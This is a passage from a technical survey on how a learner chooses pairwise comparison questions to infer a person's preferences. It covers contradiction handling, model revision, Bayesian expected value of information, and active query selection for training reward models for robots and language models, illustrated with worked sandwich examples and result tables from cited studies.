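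Certificates also help the learner decide what to ask again. By Helly's theorem, if a person's answers contradict each other in a linear model with d criteria, then some d or fewer of those answers can't all be true. If 20 answers about four criteria conflict, the learner can show the person four or fewer conflicting answers and ask which one is wrong.

To find such a set, the learner removes each answer in turn and puts it back only if the contradiction disappears. This takes at most 20 linear programs. If the person confirms every answer in the set, the preference model itself may be wrong.

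### Changing the preference model

The pattern of the consistent groups may show whether the contradictions come from the person's mistakes or from a wrong model. Adam and Destercke consider someone who puts a weight of 0.7 on whichever of two scores is higher. This person answers as if the first criterion had a weight of 0.7 when the first score is higher in both alternatives, and a weight of 0.3 when the second score is higher in both. A learner based on a weighted sum then finds two separate groups of about equal size, whereas the groups overlapped heavily in the example with three random mistakes.

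These are small examples, and real answers may not form such clear patterns. In 2025, LIAS still described finding the source of a contradiction as an open problem. Existing repairs assume in advance either that the answers are wrong or that the model is.

If the model is wrong, the learner can keep all the answers and fit a different model to them. The 2023 poster by Adam and Destercke gives the average loss before and after this change, for runs where the learner detected that its model was wrong.

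| Type of error | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The learner assumed no interactions, but the person's preferences had complex ones | 0.095 | 0.068 |
| True and assumed models differed, but neither had interactions | 0.103 | 0.006 |

Changing the model removed 94% of the loss when both models had the same number of parameters, but only 28% when the new model was more complex. Adam and Destercke suggest that the complex model had too many new parameters to estimate. With four criteria, a weighted sum has 3 free parameters and a full Choquet integral has 14. They also suspect that their questioning strategy suited the complex model poorly.

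Changing models may work less well in practice than these results suggest. The simulated learner appears to have switched to the right type of model, but a real learner wouldn't know which type was right.

Destercke proposes moving gradually to larger model families, each containing the previous one. With ten criteria, the learner could start with a weighted sum, which has 9 free parameters. After a contradiction, it could allow pairs of criteria to interact, which raises the number to 54, before considering the full Choquet integral, which has 1,022. LIAS explains that the steps should be small because the more parameters a model has, the less the learner can infer from the existing answers about which alternative to recommend.

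A contradiction that disappears after the model is changed doesn't prove that the old model was wrong, because richer models can fit more answers, including mistaken ones. If the learner changes the model whenever someone makes a mistake, it may have to ask many more questions to estimate interactions that don't exist.

A richer model may not resolve the contradiction either. The person in the earlier example wants the cheapest sandwich with a flavour score of at least 8, and prefers fish to duck and duck to ham. Under a Choquet integral, with v as the weight of flavour alone, fish is worth 4 + 4v, duck 10v and ham 7. Preferring fish to duck requires v to be at most 2/3, while preferring duck to ham requires it to be at least 0.7, so the two answers still conflict. An ordered weighted average fails too. A model with a separate curve for each criterion could fit these answers by giving a much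 higher value to a flavour score of 8 than to a score of 7.

If someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no model that gives each alternative a single value can represent their answers. Mayag, Grabisch and Labreuche (2011), in *Dealing with inconsistencies in the representation of ordinal information*, propose an algorithm for resolving such cycles and other conflicts that a Choquet integral limited to pairs of criteria can't represent.

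Destercke also suggests treating the model's assumptions as uncertain statements. For example, the assumption that criteria don't interact could have a certainty of 0.6, and the learner could drop it if more certain answers contradicted it. This would handle the person's mistakes and the model's errors in the same framework, but it is only a proposal.

### Explaining a conclusion so that the person can correct it

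Multipliers such as 7 and 1 make a conclusion easy to check but are not an explanation in everyday terms. Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-initiative scenarios for recommendations and explanations with defeasible inferences*, propose breaking an explanation into smaller comparisons. Their example compares two hotels on five criteria. The first scores 7 on price, 4 on stars, 8 on transport and 4 on each of the other two. The second scores 5 on price, 6 on stars, 5 on transport and 6 on each of the other two.

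The learner can explain its preference for the first hotel in two parts. The better price outweighs having fewer stars, and the better transport outweighs the lower scores on the remaining criteria. If the person accepts both parts, they should also accept the conclusion, because the model adds up the values of the criteria.

If the person's earlier answers support only one of the parts, the learner can present the other as a hypothesis and ask whether the person agrees, so the explanation also serves as a new question. This builds on *Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model* (2023), which introduced explanations with steps that the earlier answers don't yet imply.

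Destercke sketches what happens when the person objects to a recommendation. The learner recommends x over y with a certainty of 0.3, based on one statement with a certainty of 0.8 and another with a certainty of 0.3. The person finds the recommendation implausible, so the learner shows them both statements and asks whether one was wrong. They withdraw the weaker one and assert its opposite with a certainty of 0.6. The learner now recommends y over x with a certainty of 0.6.

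Such a dialogue could expose a mistake even if the answers don't contradict each other. In the earlier example, the set-based learner recommended ham with zero regret to someone who would have preferred duck. An explanation would trace "ham over duck" back to the mistaken answer about fish and duck, and the person might notice the error.

People might also accept a wrong conclusion because the explanation sounds convincing. Destercke leaves open whether the learner should choose highly plausible explanations, which are more likely to persuade, or less plausible ones, which are more likely to reveal a contradiction. It is also unclear how to update the learner's beliefs when the person withdraws a statement.

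As of April 2026, Gaudillier and colleagues had not formally defined the dialogue, implemented it or evaluated its effect on recommendations. We won't know whether people can find their own mistakes this way until someone tests it with users.

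## Choosing comparisons with probabilities

A learner that uses probabilities starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights before the person has answered any questions. It also needs a *response model*, which gives the probability of each answer for every possible set of weights. With both, the learner can recover from a wrong answer and calculate how useful each question is likely to be before asking it.

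### Response models and the update

The simplest response model gives every question the same error rate, but people are more likely to choose the worse option when the two are nearly equal. The Bradley–Terry model, which Defresne and colleagues used to fit weights, allows for this. Dividing the difference in value by a scale s adapts the model to different people, with a larger s for someone who guesses more often. The *probit* model is an alternative in which the person perceives the difference in value plus a normally distributed error, and chooses A if the result is positive. The two models give almost the same probabilities if the standard deviation of the error is about 1.7 times s.

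After each answer, the learner applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that someone with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The person with a weight of 0.9 on flavour wrongly says that they prefer fish to duck. With s = 1, someone with w = 0.3 would give this answer 90% of the time, and someone with w = 0.9 would give it 20% of the time. If every w was equally likely before this answer, w = 0.3 is now 4.5 times as likely as w = 0.9. The probability that duck is the best sandwich falls from 30% to 12%, and the learner recommends cheese.

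The person then truthfully chooses duck over ham, and the probability that duck is best rises to 58%. Because the value of a sandwich is linear in w, its expected value is its value at the average w, which is now 0.72. The expected values are 7.2 for duck and 7 for ham, so the learner recommends duck, which is right for this person. The margin is narrow, and a different s could have reversed the recommendation.

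### Expected value of information and information gain

Write p for the learner's current distribution over the weights, and V(p) for the highest expected value that any alternative has under p. The *expected value of information* (EVOI) of a question is the average improvement in this figure:

EVOI = sum over answers r of P(r) × V(p after r) − V(p).

The *information gain* measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights, whether or not this affects the recommendation. For a yes-or-no answer with probability q of "yes", the uncertainty in bits is

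h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain answer. The information gain is

h(overall probability of "yes") − average over w of h(probability of "yes" given w).

The second term is the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person's unreliability. It is zero if answers are free of error.

The table compares the six sandwich questions when every w is equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. Before any question, ham and cheese both have the highest expected value, 7.

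| Question | Cut at w = | Information gain (bits) | EVOI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or ham | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cheese or fish | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.891 |
| Cheese or duck | 0.643 | 0.94 | 0.893 |
| Fish or duck | 0.667 | 0.92 | 0.889 |
| Ham or duck | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Fish or ham | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Asking about cheese against ham gives the most information because it splits the weights evenly, yet it has the lowest EVOI. If the person picks ham, the learner recommends duck, which has an expected value of 7.5, although ham would be better for 40% of the remaining weights. Asking about cheese against duck raises the expected value by 0.89. Knowing w exactly would raise it by 0.95, so this question provides 94% of the possible benefit.

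If the person can make mistakes, modelled by Bradley–Terry answers with s = 1, the information gain falls to 0.19 bits for cheese against ham but only to 0.61 bits for cheese against duck. Cheese and ham are never more than 2 points apart, so the answer is often unreliable, while cheese and duck can be up to 9 points apart. The EVOI falls to 0.28 and 0.78 respectively. Both measures now favour cheese against duck, so a realistic response model can remove some of the disagreement between them.

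Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that often only a small part of the information about a person affects what to recommend. Information gain is usually easier to compute, but a learner that maximises it may ask about things that don't affect the recommendation.

### Why exact calculation becomes infeasible

With four sandwiches and one unknown weight, we can calculate all these figures in a few lines of arithmetic. Three things make the calculation much harder in larger problems.

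Even if the prior is a normal distribution, the distribution after the person answers a question is not, and no simple formula describes it. In the model from *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010), the exact distribution is a mixture of truncated normal distributions, and the number of components grows exponentially with the number of questions.

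The learner can avoid the formula by sampling weights, but it still has to score every pair. To score a pair, it must find the alternative with the highest expected value after each possible answer. Vendrov and colleagues tried this with 1,682 films, which form 1.4 million pairs, and the search took more than a day. A million books would form 500 billion pairs.

Planning ahead is a third difficulty. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats elicitation as a sequential decision problem in which the learner weighs the effort of further questions against a better final decision. With 15 alternatives, looking one question ahead means checking 210 cases, and looking three ahead means checking more than nine million, because the plan branches with every answer. Standard methods for such problems also don't apply directly, because the possible weights are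 continuous.

### Looking one question ahead

Most Bayesian learners therefore choose the question with the best result after one answer. This can be the wrong choice for a longer session. In the error-free sandwich example, comparing cheese with duck first gives the better recommendation after one answer, but comparing cheese with ham first identifies the best sandwich with certainty sooner on average.

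Vendrov and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations with the films. Checking every pair for the highest EVOI reduced the loss fastest over the first two questions, but then lost its lead. It took six questions to cut the average loss to about a tenth of its starting value, as did several quick approximations. A rule that draws two sets of weights at random and asks about the top-scoring film under each took only five. So an exact search for the best single question may not be worth the extra computation, and the approximations below perform better than one might expect.

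### Normal approximations

Guo and Sanner aimed for a learner that responds within a few seconds, tolerates mistakes and handles many items. Their learner gives each weight its own normal distribution. After each answer, it replaces the exact distribution with normal ones that have the same means and variances. This technique comes from TrueSkill, a system for rating game players.

The learner then approximates the expected loss from recommending the current favourite instead of each rival. Suppose the favourite has an expected value of 7. A rival with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 gives an expected loss of 0.40. Another with a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives only 0.02, because this rival is unlikely to be much better than the favourite. The learner estimates how much each question would reduce the largest of these losses.

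Scoring every pair is still slow, so a restricted version considers only questions that include the current favourite. For a dataset of 506 houses, this reduces the number of candidate questions from 127,765 to 505. Guo and Sanner report that the restriction reduces accuracy very little, and that their best strategy performs about as well as the most accurate alternatives, many of which are much slower. The result is more convincing because their simulated people made mistakes according to a different response model from the one the learner assumed.

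The main simplification is treating the weights as independent. An answer such as "ham over duck" constrains the weight of flavour relative to that of cheapness, but separate distributions for the two weights can't represent that link.

*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) keeps the links between the weights by using one normal distribution for all of them together. The most probable weights then form an ellipsoid, and the learner looks for the question likely to shrink its volume most. For a normal distribution, the effect of a question depends only on the average and variance of the difference in value between the two alternatives. The best questions have an average near zero and a large variance. Integer programming can search for such a pair of alternatives without scoring every pair.

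This gives the polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues a way to handle mistakes. However, a smaller ellipsoid means better knowledge of all the weights, so the method has the same weakness as information gain when the person only wants a recommendation.

### Why good recommendations make good questions

Suppose the learner could recommend two alternatives and let the person take the better one. The pair's value is the expected value of whichever alternative the person prefers. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) shows that if the person answers without error, the best pair to recommend is also a comparison with the highest expected value of information (EVOI).

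In the sandwich example, cheese and duck have the highest value of any pair of recommendations, 7.89, which is also the expected value after asking the person to compare them. Cheese and ham have a value of 7.5 as a pair of recommendations but 7.75 as a question, because the learner can recommend duck if the person answers "ham". In general, a pair's value as a question is at least as high as its value as a pair of recommendations.

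The proof suggests a fast search method called *query iteration*:

1. Start with any pair.
2. For each possible answer, find the alternative that the learner would then recommend.
3. Use these two alternatives as the new pair.
4. Repeat until the pair stops changing.

When the search starts with cheese and ham, the learner would recommend cheese if the person chose cheese and duck if they chose ham, so the next pair is cheese and duck. Repeating the step doesn't change this pair. The search reaches it from any of the six sandwich pairs in at most one step, but in larger problems it can stop at a pair that isn't the best.

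Viappiani and Boutilier compared computing times on two datasets.

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the best question | 30 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Exact search for the best recommendation set | 7 minutes | 2 days |
| Adding one option at a time | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

When answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best recommendation set is no longer guaranteed to be the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier proved that it is close to the best and found the gap small in practice. A matching result holds for worst-case regret, which explains why cheese against duck also had the lowest guaranteed regret in the earlier table of opening questions.

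The result also means that the person can end the session by taking one of the two options shown, since each question presents the best available pair. The learner therefore doesn't need a separate recommendation phase.

### Gradient search over imaginary items

Query iteration goes through the whole list of alternatives in every round. For very long lists, Vendrov and colleagues let the learner search among imaginary items, whose scores can take any value. The learner starts with two imaginary items and calculates how a small change in each score would affect the expected value after the answer. It then changes all the scores in the directions that raise this value, and repeats both steps many times. Finally, one round of query iteration replaces the imaginary items with real ones.

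The table gives the average seconds per question. The greedy method builds a pair from real items by adding the item that most improves the pair. The number of sampled weights was 943 for the films and 100 or 500 for the books.

| Method | 1,682 films | 200,000 books (100 samples) | 1 million books (100 samples) | 1 million books (500 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 4.26 |
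| Gradient search, checking real items at intervals | 2.56 | 2.24 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| Gradient search, imaginary items only | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Gradient search is slower on short lists, but its running time hardly changes as the list grows. Its questions vary more in quality. On the book data, its first question had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods, and its later performance depended heavily on the starting items. It became competitive when it started from the top-ranked items under randomly drawn sets of weights.

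The same approach can also construct questions about a few attributes, with everything else assumed equal, such as "a comedy or a drama?" Like the local questions described earlier, these are easier to answer than comparisons of complete items, and the person doesn't need to have seen any particular film.

### Expected regret with Bayesian regression

The current solution strategy also has a probabilistic version. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2019), in *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression*, replace worst-case regret with *expected regret*. As their later work writes it, the expected regret of recommending x instead of y is

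PER(x, y) = average over w of max(0, f_w(y) − f_w(x)).

The learner recommends the alternative whose expected regret against its worst rival is lowest, then asks the person to compare it with that rival. With every w equally likely, ham has an expected regret of 0.5 against cheese and 0.45 against duck, and no other sandwich has a lower maximum expected regret. The learner therefore starts with ham against cheese. The ordinary strategy starts with ham against duck, because duck could be better than ham by 3 points and cheese by only 2. Ham's expected regret is higher against cheese because cheese is better than ham for more of the weights.

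The update uses the probit model. If the person could say how much better one alternative is than the other, give or take a normal error, finding the weights would be ordinary linear regression, and a normal prior would stay exactly normal. But the person only says which is better. The learner therefore fills in the missing number:

1. Draw a set of weights from the current distribution.
2. Draw a difference in value that fits both these weights and the person's answer.
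3. Update the distribution as if the person had stated this difference.
4. Average the results over many draws, and repeat until the distribution settles.

Ordered weighted averages and Choquet integrals limited to pairs of criteria fit the same scheme, because both are weighted sums of quantities that the learner can compute in advance. With five criteria, the ordered weighted average has 5 such quantities and the Choquet integral has 25.

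Bourdache and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 101 alternatives scoring (0, 100), (1, 99) and so on up to (100, 0). The person puts a weight of 0.6 on the worse score, so the balanced alternative (50, 50) is best, with a value of 50. A set-based learner can decide after one answer, but if that answer is wrong, it may recommend (0, 100), which has the lowest value, 40. After the same wrong first answer and five correct ones, the Bayesian learner recommended (47, 53), which has a value of 49.4.

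In simulations with 100 alternatives and five criteria, up to 26% of answers were wrong for ordered weighted averages and up to 17% for Choquet integrals. Expected regret fell below 3% of its starting value after about a dozen questions, roughly as many as the set-based method needed. On average, the recommendation ranked among the person's top five alternatives, except at the highest error rate, where it ranked between sixth and seventh. The wait between questions was about 5 seconds for the ordered weighted average and 35 seconds for the Choquet integral, which is long for someone answering a series of questions.

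*Active Preference Elicitation by Bayesian Updating on Optimality Polyhedra* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2019) describes a faster method. It divides the weights into regions according to which alternative is best and stores one probability per region. In the sandwich example, these are 50% for cheese, 20% for ham and 30% for duck. If the person chooses ham over duck and the learner assumes that 80% of answers are correct, it multiplies the probabilities of cheese and ham by 0.8 and that of duck by 0.2, then rescales them to 65%, 26% and 10%. If a cut passes through a region, its probability stays the same. The method loses some information, but it reduced the wait to less than a second.

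### Expected regret when the alternatives can't be listed

*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, by the same three researchers, extends expected regret to problems such as choosing which of 100 items to pack within a weight limit. The test problems had five objectives and about 2⁹⁹ permitted selections.

The learner draws 100 sets of weights and groups them into 20 clusters, so that each average has 20 terms. As in the set-based method, it then uses constraint generation to consider only the strongest rivals. Expected regret makes the integer program harder because a rival counts only under the weights for which it is better, so the program needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of rival and cluster. Even so, the average wait was about four seconds.

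The final recommendation had, on average, at least 98% of the best possible value when 16% of the answers were wrong, and at least 96% when 24% were wrong. A second problem, assigning 50 people to five shared resources, took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per question, but the average score was only about 86% in the worst setting.

The next table compares the three Bayesian methods with set-based ones at the highest error rate tested.

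| Problem | Wrong answers | Bayesian | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 alternatives, regression | 26% | found the best in 50% of runs | found the best in 36% of runs |
| 100 alternatives, regions | 22% to 25% | worst recommendation ranked above 40th | worst recommendation ranked around 90th |
| Packing 100 items | 24% | at least 95% of the best value in three quarters of runs, from the sixth question | at most 90% of the best value in three quarters of runs |

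The set-based method asked fewer questions in the packing problem, but only because its uncertainty disappeared too early. The size of the learner's advantage there may not be typical. Each simulated person cared about a single objective, which made the starting recommendation especially poor, and their mistakes followed the learner's own response model. The test with regions is less favourable to the learner, which assumed a fixed error rate while the simulated people made most of their mistakes on close comparisons. The learner did noticeably worse only when more than about 20% of the answers were wrong.

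### Aiming questions at a treatment decision

Sometimes the answers are used for a decision other than picking one alternative from a list. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (October 2026), Giordani, Even and colleagues considered the choice between two treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. The treatments affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations, and clinicians have to judge which combinations are better.

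The decision depends on one number for each type of patient, written Ψ. This is the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome of a patient on agonists to that of a similar patient on levodopa. If Ψ is above 1/2, agonists are the better choice. The learner selects the comparison whose answer gives the most information about Ψ, averaged over the patients to be treated:

h(probability of "yes") − average over Ψ of h(probability of "yes" given Ψ).

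This is the formula for information gain with Ψ in place of the weights. A question can score zero even if its answer is highly uncertain. For example, if the two treatments have the same effect on sleep and mood, how a clinician trades sleep against mood may not affect the choice between them.

Calculating this exactly for every candidate question would take too long. Giordani and colleagues approximate Ψ by a quantity that is jointly normal with the difference in value between the question's two options. The score then becomes a simple one-dimensional sum, and the learner doesn't have to refit its preference model for each candidate.

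The experiment tested the method on 2,000 partly artificial patients, with a simulated clinician and 1.37 million candidate comparisons. The table shows the average squared error in Ψ, multiplied by 1,000, after 80 comparisons.

| What the questions target | Treatments nearly equal | Mild difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random questions) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| The whole preference model | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
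| Clinicians' answers about the treatment outcomes | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Ψ | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

All three targeted methods used the same preference model, so the differences in their results come from the choice of target. When the treatments differed mildly, aiming at Ψ also reduced the loss from wrong treatment choices to about a quarter of the loss when learning the whole model. When the treatments were nearly equal, the choice of target made no clear difference. The advantage of aiming at Ψ over the third method shrank with more questions, and the two were close by 150 comparisons.

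Ψ bears more directly on the decision than the weights do, but Giordani and colleagues still measure how much information an answer gives rather than how much it improves the decision. Learning that Ψ is 0.85 rather than 0.8, for example, reduces uncertainty without changing the treatment. Their learner also treats the predicted effects of the treatments as known and assumes a single average clinician, although clinicians may disagree.

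### Good averages and guaranteed limits

In the sandwich example, after an error-free answer about cheese and duck, the learner recommends whichever the person chose. If every w was equally likely, the average loss is 0.057 points, but the largest possible loss is 0.57. With a tolerance of 0.1, a Bayesian learner would stop there because it uses the average loss, while a set-based learner would ask another question because it uses the largest possible loss.

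The average also depends on the prior, which often comes from other people's choices. Suppose 98% of earlier customers had a weight on flavour below 0.5. If the learner recommends cheese without asking anything, the average loss is at most 0.1 points, since cheese is never more than 5 points worse than another sandwich. But a customer who cares only about flavour would lose the full 5 points.

Set-based methods protect that person only if every answer is correct. Bayesian methods allow for mistakes, but Wei and colleagues note that they converge only in probability, which means a large error in the weights becomes increasingly unlikely but is never ruled out.

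The Bayesian guarantee holds only if the response model is right and mistakes are independent of each other. If someone keeps repeating the same mistake, the learner becomes more confident in the wrong weights. Sampling and normal approximations add further errors, and most of the fast methods give no limit on their size. The person's actual loss may therefore be higher than the learner's estimate of expected regret, even on average.

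## Choosing comparisons to train AI reward models

A *reward model* scores the behaviour of a robot or language model during training, in place of a human judge. Developers fit it to people's comparisons, then train the AI system to get high scores. It is a preference model like the earlier ones, but it usually computes the score with a neural network.

In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person compares two answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may have changed. The person prefers the second, so the reward model should learn to score it higher.

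Choosing comparisons is harder for a reward model than for learning which sandwich someone prefers, for three reasons. The model has thousands to billions of parameters. The alternatives are texts or *trajectories* (sequences of movements), so there is no short list of them. The answers often arrive in batches from many people.

Reward models for text usually still compute a weighted sum. To build one, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. The rest of the network turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the score is a weighted sum of them. LLaMA 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, has 4,096 features. If the features stayed fixed, each comparison would still cut the set of possible weights along a hyperplane, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the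 features too.

### Estimating information gain from a few networks

A network has too many parameters for information gain to be calculated exactly, so learners estimate it from a small sample of networks that fit the answers so far. Each network predicts how likely the person is to prefer the first option in a pair. As before, the estimated gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

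Here are two pairs judged by five networks:

| Predictions of the five networks | Uncertainty of the average (bits) | Average uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The networks agree that the person could go either way on the first pair, so the answer would teach the learner nothing, while the answer on the second pair would show which networks are wrong. A rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain answer would rate both pairs equally. *Disagreement*, a simpler alternative to information gain, picks the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

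The most direct way to get several networks is to train an ensemble, as Defresne and colleagues did with sets of weights. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses ensembles to train simulated robot arms. It favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, so it asks about behaviour that might turn out to be good. Simulated labellers answered the questions.

Training every member of an ensemble is slow, and five networks give only a rough estimate of the uncertainty. *Dropout* takes less computation because it trains one network and switches off random parts of it to produce variants, but researchers dispute how well these variants represent uncertainty.

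### Restricting the uncertainty to a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, start from the observation that neural networks have many more parameters than most tasks need. Their method, PreferenceEKF, only considers changes to the network in a limited number of directions:

1. Train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs and record how its parameters change.
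2. Extract 200 directions that describe these changes.
3. Put a normal distribution over movements in these directions.
4. Sample 100 networks from the distribution and ask about the pair with the highest information gain.
5. Update the distribution using the new answer, then return to step 4.

The update uses an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard technique in robotics for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. It replaces the curved response model with a straight line near the current estimate, which keeps the distribution normal. The learner doesn't have to reprocess earlier answers.

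The reduction is large even for a small network. With 17 inputs, the networks in the main experiments would have 5,377 parameters. A normal distribution over all of them needs a table of about 29 million numbers to describe how the parameters vary together. With 200 directions, the table has 40,000 numbers.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. They allowed 60 questions, chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Simulated labellers answered, making mistakes on roughly 5 to 15% of the pairs. The table compares choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random, using a score for how well and how quickly the reward model learned to predict new answers.

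| How the learner represents uncertainty | Gain from active choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace (PreferenceEKF) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Normal approximation over the whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Active choice clearly helped three of the five methods. It did not clearly help the subspace method, even though that method roughly tied with last-layer sampling as the best at predicting answers. The figures imply that the subspace method with random questions outperformed the ensemble with chosen questions by about 0.04. So a better way of learning from the answers helped more here than a better choice of questions. Defresne and colleagues found something similar in their routing problem, where a new way of fitting the weights accounted for most of the reduction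 in questions.

The subspace method's clearest advantage is speed. With active choice, it trained in 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the normal approximation over the whole network and 780 for last-layer sampling, and it was about five times as fast as the ensemble. This is partly because the other methods retrain on all earlier answers after every question. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to a similar amount of computation, the subspace method was still the fastest, and the three methods that rely on ordinary network training no longer learned properly.

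Zhou and Biyik don't report how many labels the method saves. They used the reward models to train control policies, and in these tasks all the methods led to policies of similar quality despite the differences in prediction.

### Making up a pair instead of picking one

A learner that picks from a pool can only ask about what the pool contains. The alternative is to construct, or *synthesise*, a pair. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, do this for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features:

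1. Sample many sets of weights from the current distribution and keep a few that differ strongly.
2. For each set, compute the trajectory that would be best if those weights were the true ones.
3. Choose the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.
4. Repeat the first three steps in different imagined environments, and ask about the best pair found in any of them.

The first two steps resemble the rule from Vendrov and colleagues in which the person compares the top-scoring films under two random sets of weights. The fourth step, changing the environment, is new. If every route for a delivery robot runs over asphalt, no comparison can reveal how much the person dislikes grass. CRED can change the terrain on the map so that the two routes differ in how much grass they cross.

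Twenty-five people answered six questions per task with CRED and with each of two other methods. One of those two picked the most informative pair from a pool of random trajectories in random environments. The table shows the median correlation between the learned and true rewards.

| Method | Moving a cup over a table | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Pool of random trajectories | 0.75 | 0.57 |
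| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead over the pool was statistically significant for the delivery route but not for the table. Tung and colleagues told the human participants what to prefer, for instance to keep the cup away from electronics, which let them measure accuracy. The study therefore shows that people could communicate a given preference in six answers, which may be easier than working out their own preferences.

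In simulations of the delivery task, the pool with random environments was competitive with CRED. Its random trajectories did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. Simulated labellers are unaffected by this, so tests with them can favour odd-looking questions. CRED's main drawback is computing time, because it searches for trajectories again in every environment it considers.

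### Pairs that are too similar or too different

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) construct pairs and try to avoid questions that people answer unreliably. They assume that each person has a favourite among all possible options, such as a particular shade of blue, and likes other options less the farther they are from it.

With the Bradley–Terry model, a learner tends to choose extreme pairs, because it expects reliable answers to them. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also struggle when two options are so different that they have no common ground for comparison. In their response model, the error in judging an option grows with its distance from the person's favourite. If a and b are the squared distances from the favourite to options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

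Φ((b − a) / (σ₀ × √(a² + b²))),

where σ₀ is the noise level and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the person's favourite lies one unit from the midpoint between A and B, in the direction of A. With σ₀ = 0.5 and the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, the answers are most reliable at an intermediate distance:

| Distance of each option from the midpoint | Probability of choosing A |
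|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 63% |

Their algorithm, Info-Synth, uses this model to construct a question:

1. Sample possible favourites from the current distribution, then compute their average and the direction in which they vary most.
2. Place the two options on opposite sides of the average, along that direction and equally far from it.
3. Choose the distance at which the answer would be most predictable if the learner knew the person's favourite.
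4. Ask the question, update the distribution and repeat.

Centring the pair on the average makes both answers equally likely. The third step reduces the uncertainty that comes from the person's unreliability. Together, the steps are meant to give high information gain without scoring a pool of candidates.

In simulations with four dimensions, Info-Synth located the favourite more accurately than random questions or the best pairs from a pool of 500 items. It clearly beat an earlier synthesis method at the higher of two noise levels, but the two performed similarly at the lower one. The setup of this comparison favoured Info-Synth, because the earlier method assumes a different response model. Info-Synth also gave the best results in tuning the steering of a simulated robot.

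The learner can often ask only about existing items. Replacing each constructed option with the nearest existing item can produce a poor pair, because the two replacements may not differ in the intended direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead select the existing pairs that most closely match the constructed pair as a whole, and calculate information gain only for those. With 100 items in ten dimensions, this was as accurate as scoring all 4,950 pairs, and faster.

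The response model is plausible, but these experiments don't directly test whether people become unreliable when options are very different. If people remain reliable in such cases, Info-Synth would avoid some of the most useful questions.

### Telling the person what to look at

People may also answer unreliably because they overlook something. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who has shown a robot how to carry a mug of coffee but paid little attention to how close it came to people. The learner first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple.

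The learner uses this list to adjust its starting distribution and to tell the person which features to focus on when answering. To adjust the distribution, it keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the neglected ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about them.

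The response model is a Bradley–Terry model in which each feature's contribution is multiplied by an attention level. Suppose trajectory A is worth 1 point more than B because it stays away from the laptop, and B is worth 0.6 points more than A because it stays away from people. Someone who considers both features chooses A 60% of the time, while someone who considers only the distance to people chooses A 35% of the time. A learner that ignored attention would wrongly infer that the second person cares little about the laptop.

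The learner assumes, without measuring attention, that people attend only to the features named in its explanation, or to all features equally if it gives no explanation.

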